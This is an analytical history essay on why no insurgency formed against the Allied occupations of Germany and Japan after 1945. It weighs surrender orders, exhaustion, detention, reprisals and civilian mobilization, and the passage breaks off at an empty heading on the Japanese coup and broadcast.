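# Why Germans and Japanese did not resist Allied occupation after 1945

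## The two occupations and the resistance the Allies expected

In 1945 the Allies defeated Germany and Japan and occupied both countries. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed a part of Germany. American forces, with some help from the British Commonwealth, controlled Japan. The occupation of Japan ended in 1952 and that of western Germany in 1955. Allied commanders had prepared for armed resistance in both countries because German and Japanese soldiers had kept fighting long after they could no longer win, and because Nazi leaders had called on civilians to carry on the fight behind Allied lines. There were scattered attacks in Germany, but no insurgency formed in either country, and scholars still disagree about why.

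In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), David Edelstein defines a military occupation as the temporary control of a territory by another state that claims no right to permanent sovereignty over it. The occupier must intend from the start to leave, though it need not set a date, and this intention separates occupation from annexation and colonial rule. Some occupiers only want to stop a country from becoming a threat again. In Germany and Japan, the occupiers also set out to remake the political system and the economy, which gave the population much more to object to than a garrison alone would have.

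### Who occupied what, and with how many troops

Germany surrendered first. According to the National Park Service, General Alfred Jodl signed the surrender on 7 May 1945 at the Reims headquarters of the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, and the Allies celebrated victory in Europe the next day. On 5 June the victors declared that they held supreme authority over Germany, including every power of its central and local governments. The Americans, British and French took zones in the west, and the Soviet Union took the east. The four powers also divided Berlin among themselves. The Army historian Earl Ziemke notes in *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946* (1975) that the American zone covered well under a third of the country.

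The United States had 1,622,000 soldiers in Germany on the day of victory, according to the chapter *Germany* in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a RAND Corporation comparison of seven American operations from Germany to Afghanistan. Planners wanted to keep 404,500 a year later, then 370,000, then fewer than 290,000. By the end of 1946 about 200,000 remained. The speed of the withdrawal is poor evidence of how safe commanders felt, because voters at home wanted the soldiers back and the war against Japan needed men.

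Japan had no occupation zones because the United States wanted to avoid the four-way bargaining that slowed decisions in Germany. General Douglas MacArthur, as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), ruled through the existing Japanese government. British and Commonwealth troops, eventually 45,000 of them, began to arrive in February 1946 and served in and around Hiroshima. Sources differ on the size of the American force at the end of 1945. Dobbins and colleagues, in their chapter *Japan*, give 354,675 soldiers, citing a War Department count, while Wikipedia's *Occupation of Japan* gives around 430,000. After the first months, according to the University of Pittsburgh, the force never exceeded 150,000.

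| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation begins on the ground | October 1944, at Aachen | Late August 1945, near Yokohama |
| Surrender | Signed 7 May 1945 | Announced 15 August, signed 2 September 1945 |
| Allies take supreme authority | 5 June 1945 | 2 September 1945 |
| Main step towards self-government | Federal Republic founded in the western zones, 1949 | Peace treaty signed, September 1951 |
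| End of the occupation | 1955 (western zones) | April 1952 |

The occupation of western Germany can be said to have ended in 1949, when the US Army stopped running military government, or in 1955, when it stopped supplying the occupation force. Ziemke uses the later date and counts an occupation of almost eleven years.

### What would have counted as resistance

An insurgency is organized, sustained armed resistance to a governing power by irregular fighters who live among the population. Armed resistance is a broader term that also includes isolated acts, such as an attack by a lone sniper or a single assassination. Protest is open and unarmed, such as strikes, demonstrations and petitions. Non-cooperation means withholding something the occupier needs, such as labour, information or food deliveries.

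An occupied population can be hostile without being dangerous. Kristen Burton, in the National WWII Museum's *Occupying Germany and Japan*, quotes a British political adviser who in February 1946 found "a strong feeling of resentment, if not hate" towards the Americans among nearly all classes of Germans. American soldiers had plenty of food and goods while Germans queued for rations, and many German men were angry at the women who sought the soldiers' favour. None of this amounted to an insurgency. The question is therefore why resentful people, many of them with military training, did not organize armed resistance.

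The American wartime pamphlet *Combatting the Guerrilla* describes an underground as a body of units that act in secret for definite ends and whose first aim is to survive as an organization. Isolated attackers can kill, but their campaign ends when they are caught or lose heart. Organization is important because a network that survives can replace them.

### The fear of a guerrilla war in Germany

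On 31 March 1945, five weeks before the German surrender, Eisenhower wrote to President Roosevelt that he doubted a clean-cut surrender would ever come on the Western Front (Eisenhower, 1945, *Letter from Eisenhower on the Possibility of a German Surrender*). Even when his armies broke up a division, its fragments fought on until his troops surrounded them. If that continued, the Allies would have to proclaim victory themselves and then take one pocket after another, by force or the threat of it. This would amount to a form of guerrilla warfare, which would take a very large number of troops to suppress. The forecast soon reached the newspapers. *The German Army*, a 5 April cable from Washington printed in a New Zealand paper, ran under headlines that called a formal surrender improbable and guerrilla warfare likely.

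In the letter, Eisenhower also forecast the opposite if the German government, or any group able to take political control, made a national surrender. In his view, the men still in the field would then no longer be soldiers of a recognized government. They would have the status of "brigands or pirates", without the protection of the laws of war, and all but extreme fanatics would largely give up. He thought such a surrender unlikely as long as any of Hitler's circle kept a semblance of power. Germany did make a national surrender, and the quiet that followed fits his forecast for that case, which people who cite the letter as a plain error leave out.

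Eisenhower also wrote of a "southern mountain bastion". Allied officers called it the Alpine Redoubt or National Redoubt, a stronghold in the mountains of southern Germany and western Austria where the Nazis might make a last stand. Accounts differ somewhat on how seriously the Allies took it. In *Zero Hour*, a review of Richard Bessel's book on Germany in 1945, the historian David Stafford recalls that intelligence experts warned of a redoubt and a nationwide resistance movement. He calls this prospect highly plausible at the time but "simply wrong". The US Army's official history of the campaign, in the chapter *The Myth of the Redoubt*, describes more sceptical officers. Most of them discounted a self-contained fortress because the Alps had too little farmland and industry to feed and arm one, but they thought a suicidal stand by remnants of the army was possible. Major General Kenneth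 Strong, Eisenhower's chief of intelligence, saw a political danger in such a stand, since later generations might claim that the German nation had never surrendered.

Reports from the field conflicted. In late March Colonel William Quinn, intelligence officer of the US Seventh Army, judged many of the stories fanciful but found enough hard evidence to conclude that Hitler was planning a final stand. Six days later, on the date of Eisenhower's letter, Brigadier General Eugene Harrison of the 6th Army Group wrote that the redoubt was collapsing "for want of both territory and personnel". Eisenhower still approved a drive into the Austrian Alps. His intelligence staff had no positive evidence of a plan for a redoubt, but they expected the German armed forces to fight on unless Hitler died or was overthrown, and the mountains were the obvious place to keep fighting.

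Well before the surrender, most German civilians were declining to fight. People joked about "sixty-one minute roadblocks", which American soldiers would laugh at for an hour and then tear down in a minute. According to the official history, Aschaffenburg, on the river Main, was one of the few places in Germany where civilians joined the battle in large numbers. Some dropped grenades from the rooftops on American troops, who took six days to clear the town. But the town's commander had hanged soldiers and civilians for advocating surrender, so it is hard to tell whether the townspeople fought out of zeal or fear.

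The occupiers prepared for resistance. *Combatting the Guerrilla* warned that underground activity might increase as the occupation neared completion, since the Nazis had long experience of fighting guerrillas and had had time to prepare. Dobbins and colleagues write that the occupiers feared German troops would re-form in small units and attack, so their first task was to establish a strong military presence throughout the country. Soldiers enforced curfews and kept their weapons with them off duty. Much of the fear centred on Werwolf, the SS plan for guerrilla groups behind Allied lines. Nazi broadcasters also used the name to call for popular resistance.

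### The fear of fanatics in Japan

Japan's leaders had prepared to resist an invasion with civilians as well as soldiers, and unlike Germany's armies, most of Japan's were still intact when the emperor surrendered. Dobbins and colleagues count between 3.6 and 4.3 million men under arms in the home islands and another 3.5 million overseas, including 1.6 million in China and Manchuria and 525,000 on isolated Pacific islands. The US Marine Corps history, *The United States Marines in the Occupation of Japan*, gives a lower total of over four million. It describes men who had fought to the end when they faced certain destruction, and whose years of training had taught them that surrender was a personal and national disgrace. Nobody knew whether loyalty to the emperor would outweigh that training.

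The Allies' most recent evidence of Japanese resistance was the battle of Okinawa, which began on 1 April 1945. The National WWII Museum's *Did the US Army Occupy Japan After World War II?* gives more than 50,000 Allied dead and wounded in that battle and over 100,000 Japanese casualties. Some forecasts of American casualties in an invasion of the home islands exceeded a million. But these figures are for combat against soldiers under orders to fight, so they are weak evidence of how much resistance to expect in an occupation that follows an order to stop.

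The Americans expected less resistance to the occupation itself. Dobbins and colleagues report that they believed most Japanese soldiers would obey the emperor, with some concern about intermittent and possibly concerted resistance from dissidents. MacArthur thought he would need between 200,000 and 600,000 troops for the first six months. His initial plan spread 22 Army divisions, with air and naval units, over 14 areas of the country. According to a September 1945 newspaper report, *Occupying Japan*, Lieutenant General Robert Eichelberger, commander of the US Eighth Army, asked for 300,000 to 400,000 men to begin with. Both troop totals cited for the end of 1945 fall within MacArthur's range. The Americans then found that they could withdraw most of this force.

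### What happened

In the chapter *Lessons Learned*, Dobbins and colleagues count American combat deaths after each of the seven conflicts they study. They find none in Germany or Japan, compared with 43 in Somalia and, when they wrote in 2003, 30 in Afghanistan. This often-quoted count covers only Americans, so it leaves out attacks on British, French or Soviet soldiers and on Germans who worked for the Allies. It would not have included the assassination of the Allied-appointed mayor of Aachen in March 1945 even if that had happened after the surrender.

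The National WWII Museum article describes limited, local acts of violence against the occupying forces in Germany that died out by 1947. These acts are consistent with a count of zero if the attackers only wounded people or damaged property, or if the Army recorded a killing as an ordinary crime. Both sources support the claim that no insurgency took hold, since any violence was too small and scattered to threaten the occupation. Neither shows that no German attacked the occupiers.

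### Six explanations and two tests

Dobbins and colleagues attribute the low risk to thorough defeat and to the unconditional surrender of both governments. Defeat mattered because years of total war had left people exhausted, with their cities in ruins and no hope of winning by fighting on. Dobbins and colleagues even suggest that the swifter and less bloody a victory is, the harder the peace will be to keep. Surrender mattered for a separate reason, which was that soldiers and officials obeyed an order to stop from someone they recognized as entitled to command them. Eisenhower's letter also treated surrender as important, but on legal grounds, since he considered a man who kept shooting after a national surrender to be a bandit.

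The RAND study adds Allied force, on the view that enough soldiers on the ground deter attacks. Edelstein, who examined 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, emphasizes other conditions. He argues that occupations go better when the population needs help to rebuild, when occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy, and when the occupier credibly promises to leave. In Germany and Japan, those conditions correspond to American aid, the Soviet threat and the prospect of self-rule. But Edelstein set out to explain why occupations succeed, which is different from explaining why they meet no armed resistance. The Soviet threat made the United States willing to stay and pay, and it may have made Germans and Japanese glad of protection, but only the second effect could have kept anyone from taking up arms.

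Any cause of the lack of resistance must have been present in 1945 and 1946, when an insurgency would have formed, and in every place that stayed quiet, including the Soviet zone of Germany. The Marshall Plan, the large American programme of aid to Europe, began in 1948, too late to be a cause, though earlier food relief might have been one. The Soviet threat is less clear-cut. American policy turned against Moscow over several years, but stories of Soviet soldiers' violence spread through Germany from the start, so ordinary Germans may have feared the Soviet Union before the American government treated it as a threat.

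The other test is whether the supposed cause was missing where people did resist. If a heavily bombed, exhausted population elsewhere fought its occupiers, exhaustion alone is not enough to prevent resistance. The obvious comparisons are Iraq after 2003 and the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting or hiding after Japan surrendered.

Neither test works well when the possible causes arrived together. In Germany, Hitler's death, the surrender and the completion of the occupation all fell within a few weeks, so Stafford's remark that resistance melted away once Hitler was dead is consistent with any of the three being the cause. Separating them requires cases where an army was beaten but received no order to surrender that it believed, or where the order came before the foreign troops did. Japan was a case of the second kind, because two weeks passed between the emperor's broadcast in August 1945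 and the first American landing.

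## Germany's surrender and the Allied takeover in 1945

Hitler killed himself in Berlin on 30 April 1945. His appointed successor, whom the Allies never recognized, ordered German soldiers across Europe to stop fighting. Five weeks after Hitler's death, the four Allied powers assumed supreme authority in Germany. How much the successor's orders explain the lack of resistance to the occupation depends on how many soldiers and civilians had already given up, and on how much they feared the occupiers.

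### Hitler's successor

In his testament Hitler named Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz president and supreme commander of the armed forces, Joseph Goebbels head of government and Martin Bormann head of the Nazi Party. He also expelled the expected heirs, Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler, from the party for trying to negotiate with the Western Allies (Marlis Steinert, *The Allied Decision to Arrest the Donitz Government*, 1988). Goebbels killed himself within days. According to Bormann's secretary, whose account the historian Perry Biddiscombe cites in *The Last Ditch*, his history of Werwolf, Bormann's last order to the secretary, on 1 May, was to withdraw the Werwolf orders and end the organization's power to carry out death sentences.

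While Hitler lived, only he could have negotiated an end to the war, and he refused. The historian Ian Kershaw told the interviewer Laurence Rees that Italy's king and Fascist Grand Council had together removed Mussolini, but that Hitler had made sure Germany had no body that could remove him. According to the Australian War Memorial's *Terms of surrender*, Hitler thought it better for all Germans to die in a last stand than to surrender.

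Dönitz was a devoted Nazi, but he decided to surrender as quickly as he could. He hoped to surrender one front at a time so that as many soldiers and civilians as possible could reach the western zones. The Germans knew the zones' borders from a captured Allied plan. German forces in Italy had negotiated their own surrender before he took office. On 4 May his envoy, Admiral Hans-Georg von Friedeburg, surrendered the forces in north-western Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark to the British commander, Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery. In his report on the campaign, reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, Eisenhower wrote that the Allies treated such local surrenders as tactical matters, promising nothing in return and making the terms subject to a later general surrender.

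### Why the generals signed

At Reims, Eisenhower insisted on unconditional surrender on all fronts. Dönitz sent General Alfred Jodl, who won only a 48-hour delay and signed on 7 May. The fighting was to stop at 11:01 p.m. on 8 May. The Soviet Union demanded a second ceremony, and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the High Command, signed in Berlin on 8 May.

In 1918 a civilian politician, Matthias Erzberger, had led the German delegation that signed the armistice. Nationalists later claimed that the army had never lost in the field and that politicians, socialists and Jews at home had betrayed it. The Nazis used this stab-in-the-back legend to attack the republic that followed. If the generals signed an unconditional surrender, it would be hard to blame the next defeat on civilians. Hitler had concluded from 1918 that Germany must never capitulate again. Kershaw calls this belief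 central to Hitler's mentality, and it was one reason he kept the war going. On 13 May Jodl told an Allied general that he knew the Allies would not allow a repetition of 1918 and that he would not attempt one.

The Allies wanted soldiers' signatures not only because of the legend but also because there was no German government they were willing to recognize. The Soviet command sent word on 7 May that it preferred to deal with the German High Command rather than a government that "actually does not exist". Steinert thinks the Soviet attitude helps to explain why Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, set aside the long surrender document prepared by an inter-Allied commission. The replacement had six short paragraphs. According to RealClearHistory's *Germany in Limbo* (2017), its chief author was a British colonel, John Counsell, an actor and theatre manager in civilian life. He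 copied much of it from the terms of the surrender in Italy, which he had found in the army newspaper *Stars and Stripes*.

The signatories act "by authority of the German High Command" in the English text, which appears in the University of Pennsylvania's *german surrender*. Yet Jodl's authority to sign came from Dönitz, as the teaching site DocsTeach notes, so the Allies relied on the powers of a president they did not recognize. The fourth paragraph reserved their right to impose a general surrender later. They used this right on 5 June, when they took supreme authority through their own declaration, which no German signed.

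Formally, only the German armed forces surrendered, not the German government. In practice, the surrender at Reims came close to the national surrender Eisenhower had described in his March letter, because it covered all forces on land, at sea and in the air, so any German who kept fighting was disobeying his own High Command.

### Three weeks at Flensburg

Dönitz had his headquarters at Flensburg, near the Danish border. Less than seven hours after the signing at Reims, Allied staff officers arranged to exchange liaison parties with him. The official history of Eisenhower's headquarters describes control of Dönitz's government as one of the main ways to secure a prompt surrender and disarmament.

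The British kept German commanders in place because they had two million German troops and a swollen civilian population in their area, and relatively small forces of their own. Field Marshal Ernst Busch announced on Flensburg radio that he had taken command of the region on Dönitz's orders and with British agreement, and that he expected unquestioning obedience. When the Foreign Office protested, officials explained that the German chain of command might be needed to discipline and feed the troops, and that the Germans would be blamed if the arrangements broke down. Montgomery threatened to replace Busch if he made another such broadcast.

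Churchill defended working through Dönitz. On 14 May he asked the Foreign Office whether it wanted "a handle with which to manipulate this conquered people" or preferred to thrust its hands into an ant-heap. His concern was whether Dönitz could get Germans to lay down their arms without more deaths.

The officers sent to Flensburg soon concluded that Dönitz had little power left. Major General Lowell Rooks, who led the Allied control party, at first wanted to use the High Command while it served Allied purposes. A day later he reported that it was decaying rapidly and could do little more than "act as a Post Office". Robert Murphy, Eisenhower's American political adviser, called the government a hollow pretence. The Soviet government did not object to arrests, and on 23 May British infantry seized Dönitz, his ministers and his officers.

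Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the head of the Royal Navy, had warned that arresting Dönitz might cause trouble in the Norwegian port of Bergen, where there were several thousand Germans and about forty U-boats. No revolt followed there or in Germany, which is some evidence that Germans were not staying quiet out of loyalty to Dönitz. The evidence is limited because the surrender was already two weeks old and local German commanders were taking their instructions from the Allied commanders opposite them.

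### Obedience to the order, or the fact of conquest?

The effect of the surrender order is clearest in places the Allies had not conquered. Early in May German troops still held Norway, the Channel Islands and Courland in western Latvia, and they laid down their arms in all three when the order came. In its last communiqué, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II*, the German High Command boasted that the army in Courland had refused any premature surrender, and announced that German forces had stopped fighting at midnight. The High Command was flattering its own army, but the troops in Courland did stop after months of holding out.

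The order was less effective on the eastern and south-eastern fronts. According to the communiqué, all the higher commands there had received it, but two army groups went on resisting after the surrender took effect. The Allies gave this as their reason for ordering the arrest of Keitel, Jodl and two other commanders. These soldiers had a strong motive to disobey, because obedience probably meant Soviet captivity. In the west, soldiers who obeyed would surrender to the British or Americans, as many already wanted to do.

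Many German soldiers had not waited for an order to surrender. In April American armies encircled the Ruhr industrial region and took more than 300,000 prisoners. Time magazine reported that Eisenhower told German soldiers that their High Command had lost control of many units and that they should give up. Their commanders were wavering too. Agents first reported that the German general in Denmark would surrender the army there, but not the SS and police, and later that he would fight on. By 21 April the Allied chiefs of staff were telling Moscow that large German forces might well surrender unconditionally, according to the official history on ibiblio.

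Kershaw's account of the last months also weakens the inference that Allied commanders drew from German stubbornness. He says that far more German soldiers deserted than in the First World War and that the regime shot many of those it caught. By 1945 most people knew the war was lost. They tried not to risk their lives and hoped the Americans or British would reach them before the Russians. If soldiers kept fighting partly because their own side would kill them for stopping, their fighting is weak evidence of what they would do once nobody could punish them for going home.

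Soldiers had sworn loyalty to Hitler personally, which was another reason to expect his death to matter. On 2 May, Orme Sargent, a senior official at the Foreign Office, told Churchill that Hitler's removal might have a big effect on professional officers, who took the oath seriously, but that he expected SS units to go on resisting. Dönitz told Rooks that the armed forces had sworn allegiance to Dönitz himself, so officers who accepted his claim had a duty to obey his surrender order. Officers who thought the oath had died with Hitler were also free to stop fighting, so the surrender does not show which view prevailed. Most of the SS did not go on resisting as Sargent had expected. On 10 May the SS commando leader Otto Skorzeny turned himself in with more than 300 of his men, according to Major Timothy Moore's *German Failure to Resist Post World War II Reconstruction*.

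The Allies worried that Hitler would be as useful to fanatics dead as alive. Dönitz announced that Hitler had fallen fighting Bolshevism. To counter the myth of a martyr, General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, authorized Eisenhower to publicize a story from Himmler's peace contacts that Hitler had suffered a brain haemorrhage. Soviet officials said they doubted his death, and in September some news reports still claimed that he was alive. If many Germans had been ready to fight for a living Hitler, these reports would have given them a reason, though it is unclear how many Germans believed them. His death mattered mainly because it removed the one man who had forbidden surrender.

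None of this explains why civilians did not resist, since they were under no military order to stop fighting. Biddiscombe quotes a report in which an SS guerrilla band in American-held territory complained that "the civilians are glad the war is over for them" and that they barred their doors to German soldiers who still wanted to fight. For civilians, the war had ended when Allied troops arrived, before any surrender.

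### Prisoners, internment and reprisals

The Allies did not count on this mood lasting. Kenneth McCreedy's *Planning the Peace* (1995) describes how their planners prepared from 1943 for a sudden German collapse like that of 1918. A plan from autumn 1943 called for 25 divisions to occupy the whole country. During the advance Eisenhower ordered his armies to leave no town unoccupied and no pocket of German troops behind them. In March 1945 the Americans activated the Fifteenth Army to garrison the Rhineland against sabotage. Biddiscombe contrasts this with the German occupations of Russia and Yugoslavia, where gaps in control had allowed large guerrilla movements to grow.

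The largest measure was detention. The Allies took millions of German soldiers prisoner and held some of them for several years. In April 1945 Churchill announced that the Allies would keep captured German officers for as long as a guerrilla threat existed. The Americans held hundreds of thousands of men for months in the Rhine meadow camps, makeshift enclosures along the river. A main purpose of holding them was to prevent Werwolf activity.

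American forces also interned civilians, mostly as suspected Nazis or security risks. They held about 1,000 in late March, 30,000 in late June and more than 100,000 by the end of 1945. Biddiscombe estimates that the four powers together interned several hundred thousand suspected Nazis that year. Conditions in the civilian camps were often poor.

The Allies put Germans outside the camps under a curfew, restricted their travel and banned meetings of more than five people, which ended nearly all political activity. Germans had to hand in their weapons, including hunting rifles, so farmers could not keep wild animals off their crops. The Allies closed newspapers and the post and censored them when they reopened. They also banned Boy Scout troops. On 20 May, military police in Cologne fired over the heads of a crowd that had come to welcome concentration camp prisoners home. Biddiscombe calls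 the gathering the first major anti-Nazi demonstration after the war, and he blames the shooting on the zeal with which soldiers applied rules meant to stop Nazis.

Supreme Headquarters, Allied Expeditionary Force (SHAEF), Eisenhower's command, had also studied how the Germans kept control of the countries they had occupied, in the belief that German reprisals had worked well. Its own directives on reprisals were loose and left much to each army. The armies' practice varied accordingly:

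| Army | Examples of reprisals and collective measures in 1945 |
|---|---|
| American | Third Army destroyed several towns near the Thuringian Forest after sniping and an ambush |
| Canadian | Destroyed the towns of Sögel and Friesoythe |
| French | French and Moroccan soldiers sacked and partly destroyed Marbach |
| British | Relatively few reprisals; one admiral wrote that killing hostages was "not in accordance with our usual methods" |

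Biddiscombe also lists forced evacuations and hostage-taking, and soldiers shot some of the hostages. Invading troops had orders to execute on the spot anyone in civilian clothes who hid weapons or fired on them, and they executed scores of Germans for this in 1945. Fines and curfews on whole communities continued as late as 1948.

### Did the threat of force keep Germany quiet?

The political scientist Melissa Willard-Foster (2009) argues in *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender* that scholars and politicians who treat Germany and Japan as model occupations often overlook how those occupations began. In this early period, she writes, "latent violence figured prominently". The United States was willing to use coercion to deter and counter resistance. She argues that any explanation of why the occupations stayed peaceful must take that threat into account.

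Deterrence applies to people who were free to resist but chose not to because they expected punishment, whereas prisoners could not join an underground whether or not they were afraid. Detention must have mattered in 1945, since the camps held many of the men best trained to fight. Yet no insurgency formed as they came home over the next few years.

Good evidence shows that ordinary Germans feared reprisals. Captured Werwolf members told interrogators that they often had as much trouble evading German civilians as Allied troops. Many Germans reported saboteurs because they expected the whole community to suffer otherwise, and some were tempted to disarm the guerrillas themselves. A few Werwolf supporters had hoped that harsh reprisals would push uncommitted people to side with the Nazis, as reprisals have strengthened resistance in other wars, but Biddiscombe finds that the opposite happened.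 He treats fear as one of five reasons for the Werwolf's lack of support, alongside the Nazi Party's loss of credibility, exhaustion, the hopelessness of the cause and a widespread view that guerrilla war was illegitimate. A villager who hated the Nazis and wanted the war to end would have reported a saboteur even without the threat of reprisals.

Deterrence does not easily explain why the British zone was quiet. British commanders had few troops relative to the German population in their area and carried out few reprisals, yet they met only light guerrilla activity. Biddiscombe thinks the French and the Soviets, whom he calls the least benevolent of the conquerors, probably had the most trouble. If punishment were the main cause of quiet, the harsher occupiers should have met less resistance.

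The comparison has two weaknesses. The British may have carried out few reprisals because there was little resistance to punish. Threats that work also rarely have to be carried out. Germans in the north knew what Allied armies could do, because Canadian troops had destroyed Sögel and Friesoythe, both in what became the British zone, weeks before the surrender. The British case is therefore evidence against the view that frequent reprisals kept Germany quiet, but weaker evidence against Willard-Foster's claim about latent force, which was present in every zone.

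Her argument fits later events less well. The Allies began to lift the bans on political activity after the Potsdam Conference in the summer of 1945, and most of the American troops had left by the end of 1946, yet resistance did not grow as the threat receded. Fear may have helped prevent resistance in the first months, when an underground would have had to organize, but something else must have prevented it afterwards. Early in 1947, British intelligence officers reported that resistance to Allied rule could reasonably have been expected if cold and hunger had not governed how Germans behaved.

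## Japan's plan to fight with civilians and its surrender in August 1945

Japan surrendered before any foreign soldier had landed on its four main islands, which makes it a better test than Germany of whether an order from a country's leaders can end resistance. In the months before the surrender, the government had prepared civilians to fight alongside the army.

### A battle to prevent an occupation

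Japan's plan for defending the home islands was called Ketsu-Go, or Operation Decisive. According to the historian Richard Frank in the National WWII Museum's *There Are No Civilians in Japan*, Japan's leaders knew early in 1945 that the war was going badly but rejected any form of surrender. They believed that the Americans had enormous material power but brittle morale. They planned to use massed ground and air forces against the first landing, which they correctly expected in southern Kyushu, the southernmost main island. Even if the landing succeeded, they hoped to cause so many casualties that the United States would negotiate. They wanted a peace that would keep foreign troops out of Japan and leave the old order in place.

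The High Command issued its plan, Ketsu-Go, in April 1945, according to RealClearHistory's *How MacArthur Was Going to Invade Japan* (2015). American planners expected "a fierce and active resistance by the entire population", and Japanese officers did plan for something similar. If the Americans got past the coast, guard units and civilian defence units, built around regular soldiers, were to wage guerrilla war inland and cut off supplies. But these guerrillas were meant to help an army still fighting, on the orders of a government still at war. Ketsu-Go was meant to prevent surrender and occupation, so it was not a plan for resisting an occupation after a surrender.

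On 8 June an imperial conference, a formal meeting of Japan's leaders in the emperor's presence, adopted a policy of fighting to the end. Its stated aims were to preserve the "national polity", the political order with the emperor at its centre, and to defend the homeland. The policy disappointed officials who wanted peace, but Shoji shows in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War* that the cabinet had deliberately shortened the list of war aims. Hisatsune Sakomizu, the chief cabinet secretary, later wrote that ministers took the text to mean that Japan would have achieved its objective, and could stop fighting, if the throne and the homeland survived. The army accepted the shorter list but thought Japan could secure these aims only by striking a heavy blow against an invasion.

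Sakomizu and the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, described this hidden meaning after the war, when both had reason to present themselves as early peacemakers. But the text did change. Earlier statements had included the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for the bloc of Asian countries it dominated, which no compromise peace could have preserved. The shorter list also made it easier to tell soldiers in August that they could stop without having lost what they were fighting for.

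### The Volunteer Fighting Corps

*Women in Combat* (Hayashida 2015), which compares how Britain and Japan mobilized women, gives the most detailed account of the civilian force. The Japanese government first created the National Volunteer Force, an organization for labour and civil defence. It then decided that the army could turn the organization's units into a Volunteer Fighting Corps wherever the enemy landed.

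| | National Volunteer Force | Volunteer Fighting Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet decision, 23 March 1945 | Cabinet decision, 13 April; Volunteer Services Act, 22 June 1945 |
| Men | Up to 65 | 15 to 60 |
| Women | Up to 45 | 17 to 40 |
| Task | Air defence, firefighting, repairs, transport, food production | Defence and combat under army command |

Despite the name, membership was compulsory, and people who failed to report to their local unit faced a fine. Members of the fighting corps counted as combatants in law, though not as regular soldiers, and officers could punish them under military regulations. The state promised a pension to the families of members who died, and a place for the dead at Yasukuni, the shrine to Japan's war dead. Members had no uniforms, but each was to wear a small white patch with the character for "combat" and the member's name.

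Sources disagree about the size of the corps and when it began. Hayashida gives 28 million members. Frank gives 18 to 20 million and dates the mobilization to March, while Christopher Klein, writing for History.com, dates it to February. The force was created in steps, which may explain some of the confusion over dates. Hayashida's chronology is the most precise. All the totals are for people the government could call on, whether or not they had a weapon or any training.

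### How much of the corps existed?

The labour organization existed. In May 1945 the Auckland Star reported a Tokyo radio announcement that men up to 65 and women up to 45 in the capital would join a volunteer corps for civil defence, to be completed that month. The fighting corps existed in some regions, mostly where people expected a landing. In Aichi, a coastal prefecture with many munitions factories, officials raised the age limit for women to 60 and gave the volunteers a strong combat role.

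The army area that included Aichi also set up a Student Volunteer Force. One teacher and one student from every girls' school and youth school in six prefectures were to attend a week of training. Seven soldiers and five army nurses taught the women first aid, how to distribute boiled rice and how to throw grenades, presumably so that they could teach their classmates. Even in the region that took the idea most seriously, a week's course for two people per school was not enough to create a trained militia.

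The army gave some units rifles but could not arm everyone, and many members would have had to fight with sickles, hatchets, knives and hammers. At an aircraft factory in Chiba, near Tokyo, workers had trained during their breaks as early as the winter of 1944, the men with bamboo spears and the women with pole swords. The instructors wanted each worker to kill ten of the enemy. Suzuki thought such training excessive and asked for it to stop. He wanted volunteers to keep producing while they prepared defences.

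Hayashida also reports that neither the government nor the army was eager to turn the labour units into fighting ones. Two historians she cites, Koide and Kurahashi, conclude from the case of Aichi that the main aim was to prevent chaos after a landing and to guide public opinion. After as many as 220,000 civilians came under American protection in the battle of Okinawa, officials feared that people on the main islands would also give themselves up and get in the army's way. They had too few vehicles and too little food to evacuate these civilians, so they hoped to control them by enrolling them in the units.

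If this was the main aim, the corps is poor evidence that civilians were eager to fight, and its creation suggests that the government doubted they were.

On 21 July 1945 a senior American air force intelligence officer circulated a report declaring that the entire population was a proper military target, because Japan no longer had any civilians. Frank thinks the officer was reacting to the law, which had made it impossible to tell civilians from combatants, and was neither exaggerating nor making a racist excuse for killing. The officer also had the example of Saipan, a Pacific island where about 13,000 of some 20,000 Japanese civilians died in 1944, several thousand of them by killing themselves to avoid capture. But the Japanese army had told the civilians on Saipan that the Americans would torture and exterminate them. The suicides show how much they feared capture, not that they would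 have attacked an occupier who did not do these things.

In *Waiting Till Midnight*, Roger Buckley (1990) thinks that a "hungry, demoralized but resigned nation" would have accepted an order to fight on. He also notes an American estimate that more than eight million Japanese men of military age were still civilians on 15 August. His view and the officials' fears are both guesses about a battle that never took place. Even if Buckley is right, he is describing people who would have obeyed their government, which was about to order them to stop fighting.

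### The emperor's decision

In spring 1945 the emperor showed great interest in a battle for the home islands but, according to Shoji, lost faith in it during June. He sent aides to inspect the beaches east of Tokyo. General Yoshijiro Umezu, the army chief of staff, came back from Manchuria and told him that the army there had ammunition for only one battle, and the emperor reasoned that forces at home were worse equipped. Admiral Kiyoshi Hasegawa reported that the navy was fitting suicide boats with used car engines. On 20 June the emperor told the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, that he wanted an early end to the war.

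On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally. The Americans destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, and the next day the Americans bombed Nagasaki. Japan's leaders met the same day. Umezu conceded that the Americans would get some troops ashore but was confident the army could inflict severe casualties. The leaders could not agree, and the emperor decided to accept the declaration. He complained that the defences of the most important beach were unfinished. "Your plans are never executed," he told the commanders. "Given that, how can we win the war?"

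Japan accepted the terms on 10 August on the understanding that they did not affect the emperor's powers as sovereign. *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter in General MacArthur's official report on the war, reproduces the American reply, which made the emperor and his government subject to the Supreme Commander and required the emperor to order all Japanese forces everywhere to stop fighting and give up their arms.

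The reply did not promise that the emperor would keep his throne, and the army minister, Korechika Anami, objected to it. According to the army's war diary, the emperor reassured him on 12 August: "Do not worry, Anami, I have conclusive proof." Shoji suggests that the emperor relied on reports from Japanese diplomats in neutral countries, who believed that the Americans had accepted the substance of Japan's condition. The leaders were still divided on 14 August, and the emperor again decided to surrender. He said that Japan could at least hope to rebuild "as long as some seeds remain".

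### The coup and the broadcast

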